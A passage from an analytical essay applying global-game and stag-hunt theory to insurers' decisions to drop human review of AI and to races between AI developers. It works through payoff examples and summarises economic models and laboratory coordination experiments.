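Another argument for risk dominance derives the insurers' beliefs about each other from a small doubt about the payoffs, rather than assuming them. Each party sees the true payoffs with a small private error, so it can't be sure what the others have seen. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) call this a global game in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*.

Suppose that a regulator's unconditional fine f replaces the clients' penalty, so that T is 8 − f and P is 3 − f, while R stays at 6 and S at 0. Restraining instead of racing gains an insurer f − 2 if its competitor restrains and f − 3 if its competitor races. If the insurer gives its competitor's restraint probability p, the expected gain is

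p(f − 2) + (1 − p)(f − 3) = f − 3 + p

If both insurers know f, racing is dominant when f is below 2, and restraint is dominant when f is above 3. When f is between 2 and 3, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria.

Now suppose the regulator hasn't announced the fine, and each insurer's lawyers estimate it. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before the lawyers report, the insurers have no reason to think any one fine is more likely than another.

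An insurer races if its estimate is below 2 and restrains if its estimate is above 3, whatever it expects the other to do. This can affect Firm A's choice even if its own estimate is between 2 and 3. Suppose Firm A's estimate is 2.1, so it must be 90 per cent sure that Firm B will restrain before it does so itself. There is a 24 per cent chance that Firm B's estimate is below 2, in which case Firm B will race. Firm A can therefore be at most 76 per cent sure that Firm B will restrain, so it races too.

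The same reasoning applies to any estimate below about 2.15. Once both insurers understand that, an insurer with an estimate of 2.2 also races, because its competitor's estimate may be below 2.15. A similar argument works downwards from 3. An insurer with an estimate just below 3 restrains, because its competitor may well have an estimate above 3 and restrain too. Each round of reasoning settles what to do at more of the possible estimates.

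| Round of reasoning | Race if the estimate is below | Restrain if the estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 2.36 | 2.64 |
| Limit | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The two columns meet at 2.5. An insurer whose estimate is exactly 2.5 thinks its competitor's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so p is one half and the expected gain from restraint is 2.5 − 3 + 0.5 = 0. With smaller errors, the reasoning takes more rounds, but the switching point stays the same.

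With f known, joint restraint is risk-dominant exactly when f exceeds 2.5. This example fits Carlsson and van Damme's proof that, in games with two parties and two choices, the parties have to follow risk dominance as the errors shrink towards zero. The 50 per cent belief that seemed arbitrary before is now the belief of an insurer at the switching point. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, points out that parties acting separately will generally fail to coordinate efficiently in such games. If the fine is 2.4, the insurers race and get 0.6 each, even though joint restraint would give them 6 each and would be an equilibrium if they knew the fine.

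The insurers may race even when they are almost certain that joint restraint is possible. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give a formula for how far such certainty can extend. Suppose both insurers estimate the fine at 2.4, and their errors have a standard deviation of only 0.006. Each is then 99 per cent sure that the fine exceeds 2.2, 99 per cent sure that the other is 99 per cent sure of it, and so on through ten levels. Both still race. The remaining doubt matters because a long chain of beliefs about beliefs connects their situation to cases where an insurer would certainly race. Morris and Shin note that van Damme compares this with Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, where a small doubt about the other side can also have large consequences.

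A board probably wouldn't work through all these levels, and Morris and Shin argue that it doesn't have to. It can estimate the fine, assume that its competitor is equally likely to restrain or race, and do whatever is best on that assumption. This leads to the same choice as the full chain of reasoning.

### Where the argument stops working

The rounds of reasoning need a starting point at each end. If no possible fine made restraint dominant, the right-hand column of the table would have no first entry, and nothing would rule out an insurer that races at every estimate. Morris and Shin, and also Levin, call the assumption that both extremes are possible "limit dominance". The argument depends on this assumption even when the extremes are very unlikely.

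A conditional penalty doesn't meet this assumption. Suppose the insurers are unsure about the clients' penalty c instead of a regulator's fine. If c is below 2, racing is dominant. But no value of c makes restraint dominant, because an insurer whose competitor races never faces the penalty. The reasoning can therefore start from low values of c but not from high ones. When the errors are small, it rules out restraint at estimates up to about 5, the point where joint restraint becomes risk-dominant. Two equilibria remain, one in which the insurers restrain whenever their estimates exceed about 5 and one in which they always race.

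| Restraint becomes | Conditional penalty above | Unconditional penalty above |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an equilibrium | 2 | 2 |
| Risk-dominant | 5 | 2.5 |
| Dominant | Never | 3 |

Small doubts can thus undo joint restraint under a weak conditional penalty, but not joint racing under a strong one. Morris and Shin describe a related test by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, who call an equilibrium robust if the parties can still almost always play it after any small change in what they know about the payoffs. An equilibrium is robust if the parties' belief thresholds for it add up to no more than 1. At a conditional penalty of 3, each insurer's threshold for joint racing is 1/4, so the thresholds add up to 1/2 and joint racing is robust.

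The argument also depends on the doubt being private. Suppose a newspaper publishes its own estimate of the fine. Each insurer learns something about the fine, and also something about what its competitor has read. If the newspaper is accurate enough, the insurers can coordinate on its report, and more than one equilibrium can return. With σ for the standard deviation of the private errors and τ for that of the public one, Morris and Shin show that the insurers have a single way to play, whatever the public estimate is, only if

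(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

At σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the left side is about 3.5 and the condition holds. If the newspaper is as accurate as the lawyers, with τ = 0.1, the left side is about 67 and the condition fails. Then, for public estimates near 2.5, two insurers may both expect restraint or both expect racing, and either expectation would prove correct.

Public information has a large effect even when the condition holds. At σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, a newspaper estimate of 2.4 raises the switching point from 2.5 to about 2.73, measured as an insurer's best estimate after reading the newspaper. A newspaper estimate of 2.6 lowers it to about 2.27. The insurers give the newspaper more weight than its accuracy about the fine justifies, because it is also evidence of what the other insurer will do. Morris and Shin think this may be why financial markets seem to overreact to central banks'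 public announcements.

A regulator could remove any doubt about the size of the fine by announcing it officially. If the announced fine were 2.7, joint restraint and joint racing would both be equilibria, though restraint would be risk-dominant. Only a fine above 3 would guarantee restraint whatever the insurers believed. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledge that public information can also arise within the game, for example through market prices. Insurers publish premiums, and a competitor might infer from a sudden price cut that the reviewers have gone. Morris and Shin also list the objection that it makes little sense to debate how accurate private and public signals are if nobody knows what these signals are in real life.

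Global games therefore give a reason to expect racing when restraint is only barely stable and each insurer has mostly private information. They don't show that the risk-dominant outcome is inevitable. A credible public event might still lead both insurers to expect restraint, making it what Schelling called a focal point.

### More than two parties

Now suppose that n insurers compete under the conditional penalty of 3. If all the others restrain, an insurer gets 6 by restraining and 5 by racing. If at least one of them races, it gets 0 by restraining and 3 by racing. To prefer restraint, an insurer must still be at least 75 per cent sure that it will be matched, but this now means being 75 per cent sure that every other insurer will restrain.

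If the others act independently and each restrains with probability q, the chance that all of them restrain is q^(n−1). Restraint is at least as good when

q^(n−1) ≥ 3/4

With two insurers, q must be at least 75 per cent. The minimum rises to about 94 per cent with six insurers and about 97 per cent with ten. If q were 75 per cent among ten insurers, each would have only a 7.5 per cent chance that all nine others were careful. For that to be enough, the conditional penalty would have to be about 39.

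Independence matters a great deal here because if the others all follow the same consultant's advice, they may restrain or race together, and 75 per cent is then enough for any number of insurers. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, build one version of their model on independent beliefs and another on fully correlated ones, and their experiments mostly supported the independent version. Real insurers are probably in between. They face the same clients and regulators, which should make their choices more alike, but each has its own managers and finances.

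The theories that agreed about two parties give different answers for larger groups. In Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, the outside observer expects each party to restrain with probability 1 − p*, independently of the others, so joint restraint is risk-dominant only if (1 − p*)^(n−1) exceeds p*. In a global game, a party at the switching point thinks its estimate is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, so it puts the chance that all the others have higher estimates at 1/n. Van Damme and Carlsson also discuss a rule by Werner Güth that compares only the products of deviation losses. It gives the same answer for any number of parties, which they find somewhat counterintuitive.

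The table shows how large a penalty the parties would need under the first two approaches. The third column uses Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, and the fourth uses the 1/n belief, although a conditional penalty lacks the upper dominance region that would fully justify that belief. The last column gives the switching point for an unconditional fine, 3 − 1/n.

| Parties | Trust needed in each other party, at a conditional penalty of 3 | Conditional penalty needed: Harsanyi and Selten | Conditional penalty needed: 1/n belief | Unconditional fine at the switching point |
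|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 5 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 94% | 11 | 17 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 97% | 16 | 29 | 2.90 |

The conditional penalty has to grow quickly with the number of parties because an insurer in a large group thinks it unlikely that everyone else will show restraint, and so expects to escape the penalty. The unconditional fine never has to exceed 3.

These figures also depend on the parties being alike and having only two choices. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, whose work Morris and Shin summarise, extended the global-game result to many parties and many choices, but found that the outcome can depend on how the errors are distributed. In a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on whether the large trader is better informed. It may also depend on such details in an industry with one dominant insurer, or when insurers choose how much to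 delegate rather than just whether to.

The calculation's most demanding assumption is that one racer is enough to end restraint. If restraint among ten insurers could hold as long as at least seven of each insurer's nine competitors showed it, each insurer would need to think each competitor only about 80 per cent likely to show restraint, instead of 97 per cent. Corporate clients could bring this about by continuing to penalise racers and reward careful insurers even when one or two others had dropped their reviewers.

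## Is competition between AI developers a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

The insurers' payoffs are illustrative, so they can't show which game real competitors are playing. Economists and policy researchers have tried to derive payoffs from assumptions about risk and reward, but their best-developed models concern how fast companies or states develop AI, not how much they delegate to it. In these models, each competitor either races by developing AI at full speed or restrains itself by going more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The winner takes most of the benefit, but a disaster would harm everyone.

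Researchers disagree about whether a race between AI developers is a prisoner's dilemma. The answer depends mainly on how much of the harm from a disaster each developer expects to bear and how much it values winning. It also depends on whether one developer can reduce the danger by slowing down while the other keeps racing.

### One model, two games

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, model two countries that each want to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Despite the paper's title, the model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

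The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. Two countries that go at the same speed have an equal chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than one half. If either races, both bear a cost c, which covers dangers such as war, misuse and loss of control over the system. The expected payoffs are

R = (A + B)/2

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

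P = (A + B)/2 − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Racing increases a country's chance of winning, and this increase is worth v = (1/2 − x)(A − B). Greed (T − R) is then v − c, and fear (P − S) is v. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if v exceeds c and a stag hunt if c exceeds v.

Suppose A = 11, B = 1 and x = 0.2, so that v = 3. With c = 1, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 4, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 2 and S = −1, which is a stag hunt. A country then needs to be 75 per cent sure of the other's restraint for its own restraint to be worthwhile, the same threshold the insurers faced under the conditional penalty of 3.

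A shared disaster of this kind works like a conditional penalty because, if one country races, both bear c whatever the other does. A larger c lowers the belief threshold, v/c, but joint racing remains an equilibrium.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops AGI. Joint restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if the countries earn more from slower development in the meantime.

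### How bad is the disaster, and how good is winning?

A common argument against calling the race a prisoner's dilemma compares the disaster with the prize. Suppose a country that races alone has a probability d of causing a disaster that costs it D, and otherwise gains W. Joint restraint leaves things as they are, with a payoff of 0. Racing alone is worth (1 − d)W − dD, which is negative when

d > W/(W + D)

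If the disaster is as bad as winning is good, d has to exceed 50 per cent before joint restraint is stable. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if the disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A government could therefore be in a stag hunt even if it thinks human extinction is unlikely, as long as it sees extinction as far worse than any victory is good.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also classify the competition as a stag hunt, which is also called a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to be the first to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would therefore have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They add that losing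 control of such a powerful system would threaten the state that built it, and that the few people who did control it could end democracy at home. A state that takes these dangers seriously prefers joint restraint to racing alone, and this preference makes the game a stag hunt.

Their illustrative table gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to one that defects alone, which would make cooperation dominant. Swapping the two figures gives the game they describe in words, in which a state gets 10 if both cooperate (R), 2 if it defects alone (T), 1 if both defect (P) and 0 if it cooperates alone (S). In that game, a state would cooperate if it saw just over an 11 per cent chance that the other would too.

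Another of their examples implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards a Chinese superintelligence and a loss of control as equally bad, so it builds, preferring a 10 per cent risk to a 20 per cent risk. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build. Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain why a state might accept a risk to all of humanity, and they leave out the dangers of war and of tyranny at home. If those dangers raised the total risk from building to 50 per cent, the United States would need to be only 50 per cent sure. Their case for cooperation thus depends heavily on the size of these dangers, which they do not estimate.

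### Why a worse disaster may not end the race

A larger potential disaster makes joint restraint more attractive, but it doesn't necessarily give a developer a reason to stop racing while others continue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. A higher catastrophic risk enlarges this region.

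In the two-country example, if c rises from 4 to 10, the payoff from joint racing falls from 2 to −4, while joint restraint is still worth 6. But a country that restrains itself while the other races now gets −7, so racing remains the best reply to a racing rival, even if both countries are certain that the race will hurt them.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar pattern among firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, reports their explanation that a disaster would hit a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part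 and hope to win.

Firms in this model can become safer by degrees, rather than only choosing between racing and restraint. If one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. This resembles a stag hunt, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has two equilibria.

In the RAND model, the disaster does the same harm whether one country races or both do. Suppose that each party loses a as soon as anyone races, and a further b if both race. Greed is then v − a and fear is v − b. Joint restraint is stable if a exceeds v, but joint racing is unstable only if b exceeds v. Arguments that the disaster would be terrible usually concern a. A party should stop while its rival continues only if b is large, meaning that a second racer adds a great deal to the danger.

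Each party's choice depends on the loss it expects to bear. If a country expects to bear only half of a disaster's total loss of 4, it counts the loss as 2, which is less than v = 3, so it is back in the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game could change if two racers created more risk than one, or if one country could push more of the risk onto others.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state can make the outcome safer by pausing even if the other state races. Two states choose between racing and pausing. A win by a state that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, but a win by a state that paused is safe. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. By the paper's formulas, joint pausing becomes stable when C reaches one threshold, and pausing becomes the best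 reply to racing at a higher threshold.

The thresholds below assume that the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. The uncertainty setting measures how weakly a capability advantage predicts victory.

| Uncertainty setting | Joint pausing is stable if C exceeds | Pausing is best against a racing rival if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |

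Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. Above the higher threshold, the race is no longer an equilibrium. Both thresholds are higher at the lower setting, because cutting safety then gives a bigger advantage. A smaller prize for the winner lowers both thresholds.

This result relies on the generous assumption that a state can pause and still win. At the setting of 0.2, a state that pauses against an equally capable racing rival has a 32 per cent chance of winning, and its victory would prevent the catastrophe. A state that stopped development would have little chance of overtaking a rival. Roussel and colleagues' case for pausing alone is therefore stronger if "pausing" means developing carefully instead of halting.

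### Firms that can respond to each other

In most of the models so far, each party chooses once or without seeing how far ahead the other is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment in response to each other's progress. Each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is its total progress. A safety threshold, which represents factors such as the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

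The more capable firm determines the danger. There is no risk while its capability is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster may happen at any time, and the risk may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability Aᵢ and a rival with capability Aⱼ earn profits, with the firm's own profit flowing at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

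Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Two equally capable firms at the safety threshold can pace, which means advancing at speed g and taking no risk, or they can race. Let λ be the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly increasing risk. For each unit of current profit flow, the two courses are worth

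joint pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

joint racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem divides the possible levels of risk into three regions.

| Effective hazard λ | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

When both firms switch from pacing to racing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, both firms do better when both race than when both pace. The "racing only" region is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. A disaster might still harm the public greatly, but Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of the losses to society.

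The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. If the firm slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth without slowing its rival. Slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is larger than this loss. The firm can avoid the hazard only while it leads, because otherwise its rival determines the risk. The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the stag-hunt region exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

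In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and λ = 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. Joint pacing is worth 0.4 and joint racing 0.3448. One firm is at the safety threshold and leads the other by 0.1. If the follower races to catch up, should the leader slow down to stay at the threshold?

The follower gains on it at a speed of 1/2, so they draw level after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's progress raises its profit at exactly the rate at which the follower's progress lowers it. Its profit stays constant, and this period is worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3 = 0.1504. Discounting reduces the value of everything afterwards by a factor of e^(−0.6), or 0.5488. If the follower keeps racing once they are level, the leader races too, and its total payoff is

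0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396

It would have got 0.3448 by racing from the start, so slowing down doesn't pay. But if the follower begins pacing when they are level, the leader's payoff is

0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699

The leader therefore does better to slow down if it is at least about 17 per cent sure that the follower will pace after catching up. It can manage with so little confidence because a mistake costs it only its small lead, and it can start racing again at once. (In Fudenberg and Koh's other model of 2026, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart.)

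More patient firms, higher risk and faster safety progress all favour pacing. Suppose the disaster rate is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. If safety research sped up from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But if the risk instead rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as full-speed development.

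### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies use systems internally before they release them, so competitors may not know how far ahead a company is. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals can observe the capability only once the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds.

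The same example shows the effect, with a constant disaster rate of 0.9 above the threshold. Suppose each firm either always races or plays grim, pacing until it sees that the other has raced. The payoffs below are counted from when the firms' choices first affect their profits.

| Delay L | Race against a pacing rival (T) | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Pace against a racing rival (S) | Belief threshold |
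|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.290 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.269 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.258 | None: racing is always better |

With no delay, a firm gains nothing by breaking away, because its rival matches it immediately. As the delay grows, a firm gains more by racing secretly and loses more by trusting a rival that does. Joint pacing remains an equilibrium up to a delay of about 0.61, but it is risk-dominant only up to about 0.13. Beyond 0.61, T exceeds R and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. The danger and the prize are the same throughout the table, so changing how quickly rivals can observe each other is enough to change the game. The delays can't be converted to months, because the example isn't calibrated to real firms.

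Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a limit exists when the risk is moderate. Pacing fails at any delay if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. But joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every positive delay, however high the risk. Their theorem is consistent with this because it uses a stricter standard of equilibrium, in which each firm's plan must be the best reply in every situation that could arise, including ones the plans would never lead to. Firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators report on their internal progress before release.

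### When the harm is gradual

Delegation differs from this kind of race because the harm often builds up slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes "accumulative catastrophic risk" among the dangers of developing AI, and points out that dangers can materialise at many stages, even long after AGI arrives. An insurer that stops reviewing claims similarly adds some errors and public distrust each year, even if no single decision causes a disaster.

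Gradual, widely shared harm can leave firms closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a single disaster would, even if the total harm is the same. Suppose an insurer gains 3 by racing, before counting harm, and each insurer loses 4 from the harm when both race. If the harm is a single disaster that occurs as soon as either races, each loses 4 even when only one races. If the harm is gradual, each insurer that races adds 2 to both insurers' losses.

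| Harm | Both restrain (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 | Stag hunt |
| Gradual | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Joint racing is worth 2 in both cases. With gradual harm, however, an insurer that keeps its reviewers saves 2 but gives up 3, whatever its competitor does, so racing is dominant. If ten insurers shared the same total damage from each racer, keeping its reviewers would save an insurer only 0.4. Impatience further strengthens the incentive to race, because firms give less weight to losses that arrive years later.

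Gradual harm can also add up unevenly. If one insurer's scandal would make the public distrust all of them, the first racer does most of the damage, and the insurers may be in a stag hunt. If the public would tolerate one careless insurer but not two, the second racer does most of the damage. The game could then be chicken, with one insurer racing and the other keeping its reviewers to protect the market for both.

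Delegation is also harder to observe than a project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect states to be able to monitor such a project because it would need enormous data centres and would differ visibly from most civilian work. They are pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, since its civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable and it will spread throughout society. Dropping human review is closer to this harder case, because an ordinary business can do it without any new building or equipment. But an insurer that notices its competitor racing can quickly drop its own reviewers, whereas a developer that has fallen years behind can't easily catch up. Trusting the wrong competitor may therefore harm a firm less in delegation than in a race to build superintelligence.

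## What do people and AI agents choose in experiments?

Nobody knows the true payoffs that two insurers or two AI developers face, but an experimenter can set the payoffs, pay the subjects accordingly and watch what they choose. Such experiments can test whether parties reach the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, and whether the belief threshold predicts when they will.

### Groups that cannot talk

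Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put students in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student privately picked a whole number from 1 to 7 and then learned the lowest number in the group. A student's pay for the round, in dollars, was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each student earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. A student who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns only $0.10. Any of the seven numbers is an equilibrium if everyone picks it, so this is a stag hunt with seven levels, in which the lowest number picked limits what everyone can earn.

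None of the seven groups, 107 students in all, came close to the best equilibrium. Just under a third of the students picked 7 in the first round, but someone in every group picked a much lower number, and the students who had started high then lowered their choices. Within a few rounds the lowest number in every group was 1, and it stayed at 1. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the students were picking 1.

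The experimenters then removed the last term of the formula, so that choosing a high number no longer reduced a student's payoff, and most students moved up to 7. When the experimenters restored the term, the lowest number immediately fell back to 1. In theory, restraint can continue after a temporary subsidy for it ends, as in the insurers' game with a fund that closes, but in these large groups the gain did not last.

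Some of the same students then played in fixed pairs, and 12 of the 14 pairs reached joint choices of 7. The belief threshold helps explain the contrast. Going one level higher costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everybody else is at least that high, so a student needs to be 50 per cent sure that they are. A student in a pair needs to be that sure of only one person, while a student in a group of 15 whose members choose independently needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14.

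Pairs that changed partners every round did not settle on 7 in the same way, so group size was only part of the explanation. In a fixed pair, a student can pick 7 at a small loss, let the partner see the result, and profit from the partner's response in the next round. Two insurers that can check each other's reviewers every year are in a similar position. Ten insurers are closer to the large group if one insurer racing is enough to end restraint.

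### The same threshold with different costs of error

Two stag hunts can have the same belief threshold but differ in how much a player loses by making the wrong choice. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three such games in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*. Students in groups of eight played 75 rounds, each against a randomly chosen member of their group. In the table, stag corresponds to restraint and hare to racing.

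| Cost of error | Both stag (R) | Hare against stag (T) | Both hare (P) | Stag alone (S) | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 80% |
| Medium | 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Low | 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 80% |

A student who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects hare to pay 15 more than stag in the high-cost game, but only 4.5 more in the low-cost game. Hare is risk-dominant in all three games, and theories that look only at the threshold predict the same behaviour in each. But when errors cost more, the students responded more strongly to their partners' past choices, and their groups settled on hare more quickly and more often.

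The games also differed in the gain from moving from joint hare to joint stag, which was 5 in the high-cost game and 33 in the low-cost game. Students may have kept trying for stag in the low-cost game partly because of this larger gain, although the threshold does not depend on it.

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021) examined a much wider range of payoffs in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combining eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with a new one. Subjects chose stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose it. The size of stag's basin of attraction was a better predictor. This is the range of beliefs for which stag is the better choice, and it equals 1 minus the belief threshold.

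No single penalty therefore switches the insurers from racing to restraint. The basin of attraction of restraint is 25 per cent at a conditional penalty of 3, 40 per cent at 4 and 50 per cent at 5, where restraint becomes risk-dominant. If insurers behaved like these subjects, raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would produce some additional restraint, but raising it to just above 5 would still leave many of them racing.

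### Repeated dilemmas

In a 2011 study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Dal Bó and Fréchette chose payoffs for which joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium at one value of δ (here the chance of another round) and risk-dominant only at a higher one. Their 266 subjects, also students, played many repeated games with changing partners. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 throughout, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 0.5 or 0.75. The first two threshold columns below show the values the formulas give for these payoffs.

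| R | Equilibrium from δ = | Risk-dominant from δ = | Experienced subjects at δ = 0.5 | Experienced subjects at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Cooperation rare | Cooperation low |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | Cooperation low | A majority cooperated |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | Mixed | A large majority cooperated |

Subjects mostly learned to defect in the two treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant (R = 40 at δ = 0.5 and R = 32 at δ = 0.75). They cooperated more where cooperation was risk-dominant, but at R = 48 and δ = 0.5 it was still far from universal. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that even risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation.

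Their later survey (2018) pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation rises with the size of its basin of attraction, as it does in one-shot stag hunts. So a δ of 0.5 would probably not produce much joint restraint in the insurers' original game, even though it makes joint restraint an equilibrium. Risk dominance requires a δ of 0.625, and these results suggest that the insurers would do better with one well above that.

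### A laboratory race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave people a repeated game with a finishing line. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played the part of a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. They also received points for the round:

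| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company that had advanced further won 100 points, and companies that tied got 50 each. The winner then faced a risk of a setback that would wipe out all its points from the race. This risk was a maximum, m, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The loser faced no such risk. Fernández Domingos and Han set m at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different participants.

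A single round is not a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe is dominant, but two companies that both choose it get 2 each, more than the 1 each they would get from Safe. (Game theorists call this ordering, T > P > R > S, Deadlock.) The accumulated risk is what can make joint Unsafe play worse than joint Safe play. If each company makes the same choice in every round, the expected totals over the whole race are

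R = 50 + 9 × 1 = 59

T = (1 − m)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − m)

P = (1 − m)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − m)

S = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

R exceeds P once m is above 13 per cent, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Once m is above about 51 per cent, R also exceeds T, and the race becomes a stag hunt. Above 92 per cent, P falls below S, and always playing Safe becomes the dominant strategy. A high enough setback risk can remove the race because it lowers both T and P, as an unconditional penalty does.

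The next table applies these formulas to the three treatments. Its last column gives the average share of Unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Belief threshold for Safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None: Unsafe is always better | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
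| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

Participants chose Unsafe just as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Yet this increase in risk lowers the belief threshold from 68 to 3 per cent, and constant Unsafe play goes from risk-dominant to a very bad choice. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the prediction that participants would choose Unsafe less often at the higher risk, and the results did not support it. They later added a 10 per cent treatment, which produced significantly more Unsafe play than either of the others.

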